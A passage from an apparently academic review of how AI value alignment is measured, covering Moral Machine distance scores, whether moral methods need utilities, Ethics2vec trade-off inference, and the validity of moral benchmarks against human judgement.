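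Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models tested in 107 languages. Their distance measure correlated most strongly with how much a model favoured women (0.87), so ranking these models by distance largely ranks them by that preference. The correlations were lower for preferences on age (0.69) and fitness (0.68), and between 0.30 and 0.45 for species, social status and the number of lives.

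One remedy is to multiply each squared gap by a weight, but researchers would have to ask people how serious each kind of departure is. If the weight were instead the strength of the human preference, the first of the two hypothetical models would have a distance of 0.6 × √0.7 = 0.50 and the second 0.6 × √0.1 = 0.19. A weak average preference can still matter morally, however. Many people may think it very important that a car should not choose between victims by sex, yet a neutral effect of zero would get no weight. The weights that Gros and colleagues estimated for automated vehicles describe what drives people's choices, not how serious people consider each departure.

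Because the distance compares average tendencies over different sets of scenarios, it also cannot show which of a model's choices people would judge to be moral violations. A model's gap on a feature at most suggests that violations of some kind are likely.

### Why moderate answers score well

A model that always sides with the majority can be as far from people as one that chooses at random. In the example of the child and the elderly person, most people spare the child regardless of who is crossing legally. A model that always follows the majority therefore has an age effect of 1 and a law effect of 0, which differ from people's effects by 0.5 and 0.3. A model that chooses at random has an effect of 0 for both, so it differs from people by the same amounts. Both models are 0.58 from people, although the first always matches the majority and the second matches it half the time.

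Jin and colleagues attribute GPT-4o mini's poor score mainly to the model choosing the same side nearly every time. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) reports that adding randomness inside models while they were answering made them less confident and brought their choices closer to people's. The closer match does not show that the models had become better at recognising what people care about.

Dao-Sy and colleagues prompt a model to answer as four typical members of a country's population, then combine the answers. This reduced the distance between the model's preferences and people's by 10% to 24% for six of the seven models. For Llama 3.3, the distance fell from 0.849 to 0.668, but the correlation between its six preferences and people's was still about zero (−0.01). Its preferences had moved closer to people's overall without reflecting which ones people hold most strongly. The researchers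 acknowledge that the distance measure favours less extreme decisions, so part of the gain could come simply from making a model less decisive. They report the correlation beside the distance, which makes this easier to notice.

As with the Reddit dilemmas, whether such exaggeration is a fault depends on how the model is used. Few people would want a car to save the smaller group in a fifth of cases because a fifth of survey answers favoured it. Takemoto concedes that nobody has tested whether a shorter distance means better moral judgement in practice, and recommends asking people to evaluate the models' decisions directly.

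### Whose preferences the average represents

Ahmad and Takemoto compared every model with a single worldwide average. Awad and colleagues had found three broad groups of countries, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and much stronger in the Southern group, which also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

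*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists scores for four countries on a scale from 0, the weakest preference among the 117 countries ranked, to 1, the strongest. For sparing more lives, the United States scored 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Because the scale is relative, Japan's zero does not mean that people there were indifferent.

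With differences this large, a model can match the worldwide average without matching any one country. The average also gives more weight to countries where the website was popular. The 130 countries that Awad and colleagues compared had between 101 and 448,125 participants each. Participants chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as the final word on what societies want. Takemoto likewise says the data mostly reflect Western preferences and the trend with model size might differ for other regions.

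Jin and colleagues compared answers in each language with the preferences of countries where people speak it, instead of using a single average. Llama 3.1 70B was closer to human preferences in Chinese (a distance of 0.38) than in English (0.58) or Spanish (0.68). For most models, distance did not correlate significantly with the number of people who speak a language. These distances are not comparable with those of Ahmad and Takemoto, because Jin and colleagues used six features and measured each preference as a share from 0 to 1. An effect is twice that share minus one, so the same disagreement produces a gap half as large in shares as in effects.

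The survey's format may also have created some of the preferences. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that people's apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from the website's trolley-style choices, and report several studies with a revised format. If they are right, some of the human effects are a poor target for models to match. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving has in any case ruled out distinctions based on personal features such as age. A model that ignored age, gender, fitness and social status but matched people on everything else would have a distance of about 0.6, no better than the best version of GPT-4, even though it would differ from the survey only where the German rules require it.

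The format also hides how often models would leave the decision to someone else, because they have to pick a side. *Act or Escalate* (2026) tested newer open models, including Qwen3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, on Moral Machine dilemmas with the option of escalating the decision instead of making it. The models escalated between 68% and 100% of the dilemmas.

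## Whether utilities must be fixed in advance

Researchers can compare a model with the public on the Moral Machine without anyone saying how bad each kind of death is. Nobody can calculate expected ethical loss, however, without severities. Whether a measure "needs utilities" is a confusing question because it runs together three claims:

- Specification: someone has to state the utilities before measuring a system.
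- Estimation: researchers can infer the utilities from choices.
- Representation: a utility function could reproduce the verdicts afterwards, whether or not anyone used one to reach them.

A shopper may choose between apples and pears without thinking of any numbers, and an economist could still write down a utility function that fits every choice. That function would represent the shopper's choices even though nobody had specified it in advance.

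The table shows whether each method specifies utilities in advance or estimates them, and what someone has to choose in either case. It includes the method in *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025), which infers trade-offs from a system's own decisions.

| Method | Source of the utilities | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate | None | Nothing more, but every violation counts as 1 |
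| Expected ethical loss and expected shortfall | Specification | The severity of each violation |
| Expected Moral Shortfall | Specification | How data features translate into moral terms |
| ε-value alignment | Specification or estimation | The reward scale and ε |
| Alignment of norms with values | Specification | A preference score for each step |
| Ethical Goal Function | Estimation from people's choices | The features and the priority rule |
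| Moral Machine distance | None | The features, all with equal weight |
| Geometric method | None, according to Peterson | The cases and prototypes |
| Ethics2vec | Estimation from the system's decisions | Which harms or risks to compare |

Researchers can estimate a utility function only if one exists that represents people's judgements. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, for instance, represent each value with a function that gives every option a number. For a traveller who values efficiency, the number could be the journey time with a minus sign. Such numbers always put the options in a single order, even if people's judgements don't.

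Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This can happen even if each person ranks the options consistently. Given equal numbers of answers about each pair, the logit model that Gros and colleagues used would assign all three options the same utility. It would then predict an even split for every pair, as if people were indifferent, despite the two-thirds majorities.

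### Peterson's claim

Peterson recommends the geometric method to engineers partly because they can use it without specifying a utility function beforehand. He concedes that some real-valued utility function might reproduce the method's verdicts, and calls this an open question. He thinks the answer is irrelevant, however, because the practical advantage is that nobody has to explicitly assign utilities to outcomes.

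That advantage could be considerable. Many people would agree that a new case resembles the Challenger launch without any idea of how many needless delays would be as bad as losing a crew. But if some utility function reproduces the verdicts, the method contains unstated trade-offs, and it would be useful to know what they are.

### Recasting moral theories as rankings

Moral philosophers have debated representation under the name "consequentializing". To consequentialize a theory is to rank outcomes so that the theory permits an act exactly when no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. James Dreier's method is to count whatever is relevant about an act under the theory as part of its outcome. A rule against breaking promises then becomes the view that a broken promise makes an outcome worse.

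The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* uses an example to show that counting broken promises is not enough. Most people think Abe should keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, though two broken promises are presumably worse than one. Consequentializers usually respond by making the ranking of outcomes relative to the agent. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so the outcome in which he keeps his word ranks higher for him than for a bystander.

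Philosophers do this for different reasons. Douglas Portmore wants a theory that keeps the appeal of consequentialism without implying, for example, that one may kill an innocent person for a small gain in total happiness. Dreier thinks that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same view in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar has the practical aim of applying decision theory to moral rules when the facts are uncertain, which someone calculating expected ethical loss also has to do.

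A ranking isn't enough for the calculation, because judging both lying and murder to be wrong doesn't establish how much worse murder is. Either the theory has to include degrees of wrongness as well as verdicts, or someone has to add them.

A successful ranking does not show that utilities explain why the acts are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one could just as easily "Kantianize" utilitarianism by assuming that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises happiness. The resulting theory would give the same verdicts as utilitarianism, but few people would conclude that utilitarians are really Kantians.

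### Which theories resist

In *Consequentialize This* (2011), the philosopher Campbell Brown argues that some theories can't be recast as consequentialist. On his definition, a theory is consequentialist only if exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds picks out the right acts in every situation. He proves that this is equivalent to three conditions and finds theories that break each of them.

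One condition is that everyone faced with the same options ought to choose the same one. A theory on which each person ought to avoid violating rights themselves fails this condition. Given a choice between a world where I violate a right and a world where you do, I ought to choose the second and you ought to choose the first. Brown rejects the agent-relative solution, which ranks the options separately for each person, because many such rankings would fit the same verdicts, so none of them could be "the good" that everyone ought to maximise. This objection matters less for measurement, because someone scoring a care robot needs a ranking only for the robot, and any ranking that fits the verdicts will count the same acts as violations.

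His next condition rules out moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. Any finite list of real numbers has a largest one, so a rule that permits whatever scores highest always permits at least one act. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible anyway. Peterson has suggested representing them with a circular ranking, in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A. Every option is then worse than some alternative, so all three are wrong. But no utility function can produce this ranking, because A's utility would have to be higher than itself.

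A loss function handles dilemmas more easily than a rule about maximising does. Suppose a system has to break a promise to one of two patients, and people judge either choice wrong, with a severity of 3. The system's loss is 3 either way relative to a blameless act, but zero relative to the best available act, so the second baseline hides the dilemma. The choice of baseline therefore affects how many violations are recorded for a system, but not which of two systems does better.

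The remaining condition is that if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y can't be right in any other situation where x is available. Brown's counterexample is a rule that permits any act producing at least 80% of the most well-being possible.

| Options, by total well-being | Minimum permitted | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120, 100 | 80 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100, 80 | 60 |

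In the first situation 100 is right and 80 is wrong, so 100 must rank higher. In the second both are right, so they must rank equally. No fixed ranking can meet both requirements. The rule needs utilities, because it consists of arithmetic on well-being, but it doesn't maximise them. A theory can therefore resist consequentializing and still use numbers.

Whether this affects a measure depends on what the measure assigns numbers to. Expected ethical loss assigns severity to an act in its situation, so the 80 option can have a loss of 16 in the first row, where it falls 16 short of the minimum, and a loss of zero in the second. The reward function used for ε-value alignment assigns rewards to states, so it can't follow the 80% rule unless each state also records what the alternatives were.

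### Infinite differences and incomparable values

Many people regard killing an innocent person as infinitely worse than rudeness. Finite numbers can represent this view if the total for rudeness has an upper limit. For example, counting each killing as 1 and n rude acts together as n/(n + 1), which is always less than 1, ranks every combination of the two as this view requires.

Once there are risks to compare, a real-valued utility function can't always give one harm absolute priority over another. Suppose we rank systems by their probability of killing, p, and use their probability of rudeness, q, only to break ties. For each value of p, a utility function would need an interval of numbers to order the values of q. These intervals can't overlap, and each contains at least one fraction. But there are more possible values of p than there are fractions, so no real-valued function can represent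 the ranking. Peterson has discussed hyperreal utilities, which can be infinitely large, as a way round such problems.

Values may also be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists for comparing them. A patient might be unable to rank a long life with gruelling treatment against a shorter one without it. If the patient found the two equally good, an extra day of life would make either one better than the other, but the patient would probably still be torn. If utilities are real numbers, one option's utility has to be higher than, lower than or equal to the other's.

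In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise utility representations for neglecting this possibility. They propose aligning an AI system with standards that its stakeholders negotiate to suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. One could check whether a system meets these standards without ranking every possible outcome, but to measure severity, someone would have to decide how bad each breach is.

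Aliman and Kester start instead from the AI system's utility function, which they say must model people's ethical intuitions and reflect their variety if it is not to violate them. Their function can include the agent, the act and the person judging, so it can cover much of what Brown says a ranking of outcomes leaves out. But if people's intuitions include being torn between two options, a single number for each option can't model that.

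### Eckersley's argument from population ethics

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a utility function. The argument comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes that differ in how many people exist and how well they live. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no consistent ranking of such outcomes can satisfy all of several principles that seem hard to deny. The invented numbers below illustrate the simplest theorem Eckersley describes. Any welfare above zero means a life worth living.

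| Population | People and welfare | Comparison with the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 people at 100 | |
| Q | The same 1,000 at 101, plus 1,000,000 at 1 | At least as good, since the original people gain and the new lives are worth living |
| R | 1,001,000 people at 2 | At least as good, since welfare is equal and nearly everyone gains |
| S | 1,001,000 people at 3 | Better, since everyone gains |

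S is therefore better than P. But many people think that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If P is such a population, it is at least as good as S, and the comparisons form a cycle. The exact numbers don't matter, because the theorem requires only that R be at least as good as Q for some large enough number of extra people.

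Learning the utilities from people doesn't remove the problem. Eckersley expects human supervisors to show the same tensions when they make a series of pairwise choices. If they do, any complete, consistent ranking will contradict some of their answers. If a group accepts all four comparisons, a system with such a ranking can agree with at most three of them. A system that chose in a circle could agree with all four, and would then have a higher match rate despite being inconsistent.

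One reply is to reject one of the principles, as some philosophers do when they accept that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happier one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build this view into a powerful system while there is so much uncertainty and so little political agreement. Another reply is that few AI systems decide who will exist. Eckersley grants that the stakes are lower for now, but says the same conflicts already arise when officials or software allocate doctors' time, money and laboratory tests among patients.

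That extension is plausible but less certain than the theorem. The theorem proves that the principles conflict, but it doesn't show how often people's judgements about hospital budgets form cycles. Measuring that would take a survey, which Eckersley doesn't provide.

He proposes leaving some comparisons uncertain instead. One way is to use a partial ranking, in which two options can be incomparable. The ranking must then leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because if it left open only the one between P and S, the other three would still imply that S is better.

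Another way is to assign probabilities to rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four comparisons, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle of n comparisons, at least one must be 1/n or more.

A system with uncertain goals still has to decide what to do. It could ask a human, look for a clearly better option, choose at random or do nothing, but Eckersley says none of these is ideal. The system also becomes harder to score. If the human standard leaves two options incomparable, choosing either is presumably no violation, so the more options the standard leaves incomparable, the fewer of the system's choices can be counted as violations.

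### Inferring a system's trade-offs from its decisions

A system that decides whom to treat behaves as if it had weighed a life against the cost of treatment, even though people may be unable to do so. Bontempi infers from the system's decisions the weights that would justify them. The method assumes that each system minimises some loss, and that anyone who endorses its decisions implicitly accepts the corresponding weights.

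The simplest case is a choice between two actions. Suppose a medical system gives each patient a score and recommends treatment if the score is above a threshold. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill and 900 are healthy. Lowering the threshold slightly would treat another 1% of each group, or one ill patient and nine healthy ones. If the current threshold is the best one by the system's own standard, the gain and loss from this change must cancel out. The system therefore counts one missed illness as being as bad as nine unnecessary treatments.

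In symbols, the ratio of the losses is

L_FP / L_FN = (dTPR / dFPR) × (P_ill / P_healthy).

L_FP is the loss from treating a healthy patient (a false positive), and L_FN is the loss from failing to treat an ill one (a false negative). TPR and FPR are the shares of ill and healthy patients who receive treatment, so dTPR/dFPR compares how fast the two shares change as the threshold moves. Here dTPR/dFPR is 1, so L_FP/L_FN is 1 × 0.1/0.9 = 1/9.

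The risk at the threshold gives the same answer. One of the ten extra patients is ill, so a patient at the threshold has a 10% chance of illness. The expected loss is 0.9 × L_FP from treating that patient and 0.1 × L_FN from not treating them. These are equal when a missed illness is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

The method infers the system's ratio from its decisions, but to measure value alignment, someone must separately find out what ratio people would accept. Suppose patients think a missed illness is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The threshold should then be a risk of 1/21, or about 4.8%. Each time the system refuses treatment to someone whose risk is between 4.8% and 10%, it commits a moral violation by the patients' standard.

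The inferred ratio also depends on where the system operates. Suppose the same system, with the same threshold, moves to a clinic where half the patients are ill. Lowering the threshold would now treat equal numbers of additional ill and healthy patients, so the implied ratio falls from 9:1 to 1:1. Bontempi gives the example of a self-driving car trained in the Arizona desert and then used in the crowded streets of Naples. He argues that an Italian driver who accepts the car's style implicitly puts less weight on human life than the American designers intended.

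But the driver may not know how the car makes its decisions, and the designers may have failed to adjust it for Naples. The calculation can't distinguish a low regard for life from an engineering oversight, because it relies on the assumption that the system's behaviour is optimal. It also gives a ratio even when people regard the two harms as incommensurable. Any system that acts needs some threshold for choosing between them, but the threshold doesn't prove that anyone accepts the corresponding rate of exchange.

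Bontempi tested the method on 20 simulated systems whose thresholds he had set using known loss ratios, and recovered the ratios from their behaviour. This shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. Users of a real system might see only who received treatment. They would then know the two shares at the current threshold but not how the shares would change if the threshold moved. To calculate that, they would need the underlying scores or a further assumption about how the scores are distributed.

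Ethics2vec gets its name from representing each system as a vector, here the rates at which TPR and FPR change with the threshold, so that people can compare systems by their positions on a chart. But the rates depend on the units of the score. If one system reports scores from 0 to 1 and an otherwise identical one reports them from 0 to 100, the second system's rates are a hundredth of the first's. Both systems have the same ratio between the two rates, so the ratio is a safer basis for comparison than the distance between the vectors.

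### The car that must not be late

Bontempi extends the method to decisions about how much of something to do, such as how fast to drive. In his simulation, a car has four hours to travel 250 kilometres. Driving faster raises the risk of an accident and lowers the risk of arriving late. He compares ten rules for setting the speed, from aggressive to careful.

If a rule is optimal, driving slightly faster should raise the risk of an accident and lower the risk of being late by equal amounts, once each risk is weighted by how bad the outcome is. Suppose, for illustration, that driving 1 km/h faster would raise the chance of an accident by 0.01 percentage points and cut the chance of being late by 1 point. The car then treats an accident as 100 times as bad as being late. If the same increase in accident risk would cut a more aggressive car's chance of being late by only 0.1 points, that car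 treats an accident as only 10 times as bad. The simulated rules fit this pattern, with the aggressive ones accepting a large increase in accident risk for a small reduction in the risk of being late.

The printed formula for combining the hours of a journey contains a mistake. Bontempi's condition for an optimal rule adds up the changes in each risk over the whole journey. The weight of an accident relative to lateness should therefore be minus the total change in the risk of lateness divided by the total change in accident risk. The formula instead divides the two changes for each hour and adds the results. For a car with a ratio of 100 in each of four hours, the condition gives a weight of 100, but the formula gives 400.

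Bontempi also mentions passenger discomfort and traffic fines. Including them would make four weights, and therefore three ratios to find. A single condition for the whole journey can't determine three unknowns, so many different sets of ratios would explain the same driving. He used assumed risks and no human judgements, so the simulation doesn't test whether people would describe the car's priorities in the same way.

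### Whether prototypes do the work of utilities

Bontempi's reasoning can also expose trade-offs in Peterson's method, because a border between two principles works like a threshold. For example, suppose that several rocket launches differ only in their risk of disaster, and that their positions on the moral map are proportional to that risk. The cost-benefit prototype has a risk of 1% and the precautionary prototype 9%, so the border is halfway between them, at 5%. In this example, cost-benefit analysis favours every launch below the border, and precaution favours postponing every launch above it.

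A system that follows this map acts as if a disaster were 19 times as bad as an unnecessary delay (0.95/0.05). If researchers instead choose a precautionary prototype with a risk of 19%, the border moves to 10% and the ratio falls to nine. In both cases, the choice of prototype sets the ratio, although nobody has specified a utility. Real maps have more dimensions, and a single ratio may not be able to summarise their borders.

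The choice of prototypes affected the results in Peterson's own data. When he used the centre of each principle's cases as its prototype, two of the precautionary cases fell in the regions for sustainability and fairness. When he selected prototypes beforehand, he gave the precautionary principle two, and one case fell under either cost-benefit or precaution depending on which of the two he used. Peterson acknowledges that judgements of moral similarity are themselves value judgements. They may still be easier to make than judgements of utility. Of his 583 students, 89.5% agreed that the precautionary principle applied to the Challenger launch, and probably fewer would have agreed on a numerical utility.

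Some cases do require utilities. The cost-benefit principle requires comparing the net benefits of every alternative, so where this principle applies, somebody has to put benefits and costs on a common scale before judging which act is right. The map shows where this calculation is appropriate but doesn't replace it. The other four principles require less, though interpreting terms such as "reasonable" precautions and "significant" depletion may require the same kind of weighing.

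The answer also depends on what happens when principles conflict. Peterson says that whether a utility function could mimic his method depends on how one understands the ranking of principles. If fairness always overrides cost-benefit, the difference between them is infinite, and a real-valued function can't represent it once risks are involved. If a large enough benefit can outweigh a small unfairness, someone has to decide how large, which amounts to setting an exchange rate between the two.

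Peterson's method could even rank options in a circle. A principle applies to a whole case, including the alternatives, so different pairs of options may fall under different principles. Suppose X beats Y on cost-benefit grounds, Y beats Z because Z restricts people's freedom, and Z beats X because X is unfair. Each verdict follows from the nearest prototype, but no utility function over X, Y and Z could reproduce all three. The method would then be free of utilities in a stronger sense than Peterson claims. An engineer would still have to decide what the machine should do when all three options are available.

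## What it takes to validate a measure against human judgement

Whether or not a method relies on utilities, an engineer who uses it needs evidence that its scores mean what they are supposed to mean. Validating a measure involves checking several things:

- Reliability: would similar people, or the same people a month later, give the same judgements?
- Construct validity: does the score reflect the thing it is named after, or something else, such as skill at answering questionnaires?
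- Prediction of judgements: does the score predict what people will say about cases and systems they haven't yet judged?
- Prediction of conduct: does the score predict what the system will do outside the test?

Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the others. For example, the survey of engineering students produced almost perfectly reliable averages but didn't show that the students shared one concept of moral similarity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading if construct validity is low.

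### The ceiling set by disagreement

Suppose 70% of people favour one option in a dilemma. A system that always chooses it will match a randomly selected person 70% of the time, and no system can do better. If a system chooses the popular option with probability q, its chance of a match is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest when q = 1. A system that imitates the spread of opinion, with q = 0.7, matches a random person only 58% of the time. Two randomly selected people also agree 58% of the time.

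Over many cases, the highest match rate a system can reach is the average share of people who favour the more popular option. If half the cases split people 70 to 30 and the other half 95 to 5, this ceiling is 82.5%. A match rate of 80% would be close to the ceiling on this test, but poor on a test where everyone agreed.

The ceiling is higher if the system only has to match the majority verdict, but a small panel's majority can differ from the population's. When 70% of the population favour an option, the probability that most members of a three-person panel favour it is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%. A system that always sided with the population's majority would therefore appear wrong in more than a fifth of such cases. With an eleven-person panel, the figure would be about 8%. Machidon and colleagues used three annotators for each scenario, so some of the errors they counted may have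 come from the panel rather than the models.

### Whose values, and how many people

Readers can estimate such a ceiling only if a study reports how many people made the judgements and how much they disagreed. They also need to know who those people were. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 for such information. It found that 91% named no particular group whose values a system should follow, and 79% neither defined nor described values. Yet 90% treated values as measurable, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them.

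The substitution matters because someone may prefer one chatbot answer to another for being shorter or more polite. A system that scores well on such preferences may still disagree with people about what is right.

The exact percentages are less certain than they look. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, all closely connected with training models on human feedback, and collected papers that cited them, so their sample was bound to contain a lot of work on preferences. Two annotators read each paper. Smart and colleagues report that the two annotators agreed about 85% of the time overall, but the figures in their table average about 70%. On whether a paper defined values, agreement was 75%, with a kappa of only 0.22, which is much closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

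Their figures for panel sizes also conflict. They say that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of human raters, but also that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. Even if all 94 had used human raters, the second figure would mean that only about 22 gave a number. The finding that few papers name a group is more reliable, because only very large errors could reverse a figure of 91%.

### Predicting judgements and applying principles

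Kierans, Dutt and colleagues argued in *Position* (August 2026) that evaluations of moral reasoning mostly test whether models reflect people's values and neglect whether they can apply moral norms. They describe the "moral value problem" as predicting P(j | q, π), the probability that a member of population π gives judgement j on question q. The "moral norm problem" is to give a judgement with a valid justification derived from a moral theory's principles and the relevant facts of the case.

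A system can predict people's moral judgements without being able to apply an ethical theory, and vice versa. It might correctly predict that 80% of people would condemn a particular lie but be unable to derive that verdict from any principle. Or it might apply Kant's ethics flawlessly and judge a lie wrong that most people would excuse.

Kierans and colleagues argue that some benchmarks claim to test norms but test values instead. Moral Foundations Theory, for instance, measures how much someone cares about harm. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's suffering and a Kantian who refuses to use one person as a mere means to save others both care about harm, but they may choose opposite acts. A high score for caring about harm therefore doesn't show what a system would do. The LLM Ethics Benchmark (2025) defines moral reasoning to include applying principles, but Kierans and colleagues say its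 scoring relies on Moral Foundations Theory.

Kierans and colleagues identify gaps in shared data on what each moral theory implies, in ways of evaluating intermediate reasoning, and in tests of whether a system notices the morally relevant facts. None of the benchmarks they found filled all three gaps. Trying to fill one can create new problems. MoReBench, which scores reasoning against a list of criteria, adjusts for length so that models don't gain by writing more. Kierans and colleagues object that this adjustment rewards short answers that meet the criteria without showing the reasoning.

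Their paper makes an argument and illustrates it with nine benchmarks, but doesn't report an experiment. Its main criticism also applies less strongly to a measure of value alignment, since agreeing with a stated group means predicting its judgements. The ability to apply norms matters when someone uses the score to predict how a system will handle cases that nobody has judged.

Noticing the relevant facts matters for either purpose. A care robot may agree with everyone that it should help a resident who has fallen, but fail to recognise that the person on the floor needs help. Snoswell and colleagues found that only one of the 69 papers they examined required models to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information. They compare the usual practice to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%.

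### When a stable score has little validity

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models rank a whole set of values. Each participant sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from highest to lowest priority. Each column had a fixed number of places, from 8 at either end to 28 in the middle, so nobody could give everything a high priority. The 35 participants lived in 22 countries, and their answers fell into three broad viewpoints. The most common, which the researchers called "Empathic Protection", was the main viewpoint of 22 participants.

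Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families each ranked the same statements ten times at each of two levels of randomness, making 240 sorts. The table gives results for four models at the lower level of randomness. A score of 1 means perfect agreement or similarity.

| Model | Agreement between repeated sorts | Similarity to people's value structure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | Undefined |
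| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.997 | 0.065 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.371 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.372 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that reliability and validity are different properties. Gemini gave almost the same order every time, but its structure barely resembled the human one.

The undefined score reveals a weakness in the measure. The researchers built the human structure from the three viewpoints, but built each model's structure from the differences between its repeated sorts. A model that reproduced the most common human viewpoint exactly in every sort would have no such differences and therefore no score. A measure with this property probably does not capture agreement about values.

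Agreement was also low in a simpler comparison, which correlated each model's average ranking with the closest human viewpoint. The median correlation was 0.143 and the highest was 0.332. Ranking 140 statements in one answer may be a poor way to find out what a model prioritises. When the researchers reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average rankings correlated across wordings at only 0.099 at the lower level of randomness and 0.302 at the higher one. Zheng and colleagues say they have not established whether their scores predict harms or moral decisions in real situations.

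### Whether ethics can have a benchmark

LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on ‘Benchmarking’ AI Ethics* (2025) that no benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical. They define a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, and scoring a system on one requires correct answers. Many researchers take their test cases from moral dilemmas, which by design have no right answer. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem while writing about abortion, so that she could examine a moral distinction without the strong opinions people bring to that subject. Surveys can't supply the correct answers either, because they record only what people think.

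LaCroix and Luccioni's deeper objection is that an answer key for ethics assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Many philosophers reject this. Emotivists hold that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. Error theorists hold that people who say it are trying to state a fact but fail, because there are no moral facts. If either group is right, there are no moral facts for an answer key to record. Realism may be true, but researchers who score systems for being ethical take it for granted.

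LaCroix and Luccioni argue that even if moral facts exist, a system will encounter rare situations that no dataset contains. A chess program in an unfamiliar position can at worst lose a game, but a vehicle or a medical system could do serious harm.

The best reply to LaCroix and Luccioni's objection is that value alignment requires only facts about a stated group's judgements, not moral facts. They concede that benchmarking social conventions might be possible, and they recommend asking which values a system follows and whose they are. Their objection still applies when a company advertises a high-scoring system as "ethical".

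Snoswell and colleagues would want a system to give verdicts within acceptable bounds, but also to have adequate reasons, to be consistent across similar cases, and for any mistakes to be understandable. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, likewise suggest that a benchmark could allow a range of acceptable outcomes. Such a benchmark doesn't need a single right answer, but someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends. LaCroix and Luccioni could ask what makes that decision correct.

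Testing is still useful when some situations are rare, but it can establish less. Suppose a system commits no violations in 1,000 decisions sampled at random from its actual use. If its true rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no violations would be only 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the rate is probably lower. But if a violation could have a severity of 1,000, a rate of 0.3% would still mean an expected ethical loss of 3, which is 30 times that of system A. The calculation also stops applying if people start using the system for something else.

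### Different norms for machines and people

Reliable human judgements may still be about what a person should do rather than what an AI system should do. All but eight of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed gave models moral problems that a human would face. Dennis and colleagues point out that the right act for a person may not be right for a machine in the same circumstances.

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested whether people judge the two differently. They gave each of 1,002 US adults one of four versions of a story about a runaway mine train. The four miners on board will die unless someone diverts the train to a side track, where it will kill one other miner.

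| Agent that participants judged | Diverting is permissible | The agent should divert, or program the robot to |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the robot and the repairman about equally when the story didn't mention programmers. But the share who thought the train should be diverted was 13.4 percentage points lower for the engineers than for the robot (p = 0.001). Chen and Xie suggest that people apply stricter moral rules when they can see that humans designed the machine's behaviour. The evidence that people hold the engineers to a stricter standard than the repairman is weaker, with a difference of 7.8 points on what the agent should do (p = 0.058) and 8.2 points on what was permissible (p = 0.050).

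A robot that always diverted the train would match 78.7% of people asked about the robot, but only 65.3% of those asked what the engineers should program it to do. In a more evenly balanced dilemma, a shift this large could reverse the majority, so that the same choice would count as a moral violation instead of a correct choice.

Other experiments have given different results. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 195 undergraduates read about a trolley that would kill five people unless the agent diverted it towards one person. They rated an AI program's behaviour as less moral than a railway worker's (53.1 against 61.7 out of 100) and more blameworthy (44.0 against 31.6), whether or not it diverted the trolley. But they didn't rate it as significantly less permissible or more wrong. Another group of students judged humans and AI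 similarly when saving the five meant pushing someone off a footbridge.

The earlier findings that Zhang and colleagues summarise also conflict. In some studies, people thought it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four, but another study found no difference.

Some of the conflict probably arises because researchers ask different questions. Blame, permissibility and what an agent should do are separate matters, and people don't always connect them as a philosopher would. In Chen and Xie's experiment, 89 participants said the agent should divert the train even though they thought it impermissible. Anyone collecting human judgements to score a system should therefore tell people that the agent is a machine, say who programmed it, and ask for the specific judgement the score is meant to measure.

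### From test answers to conduct

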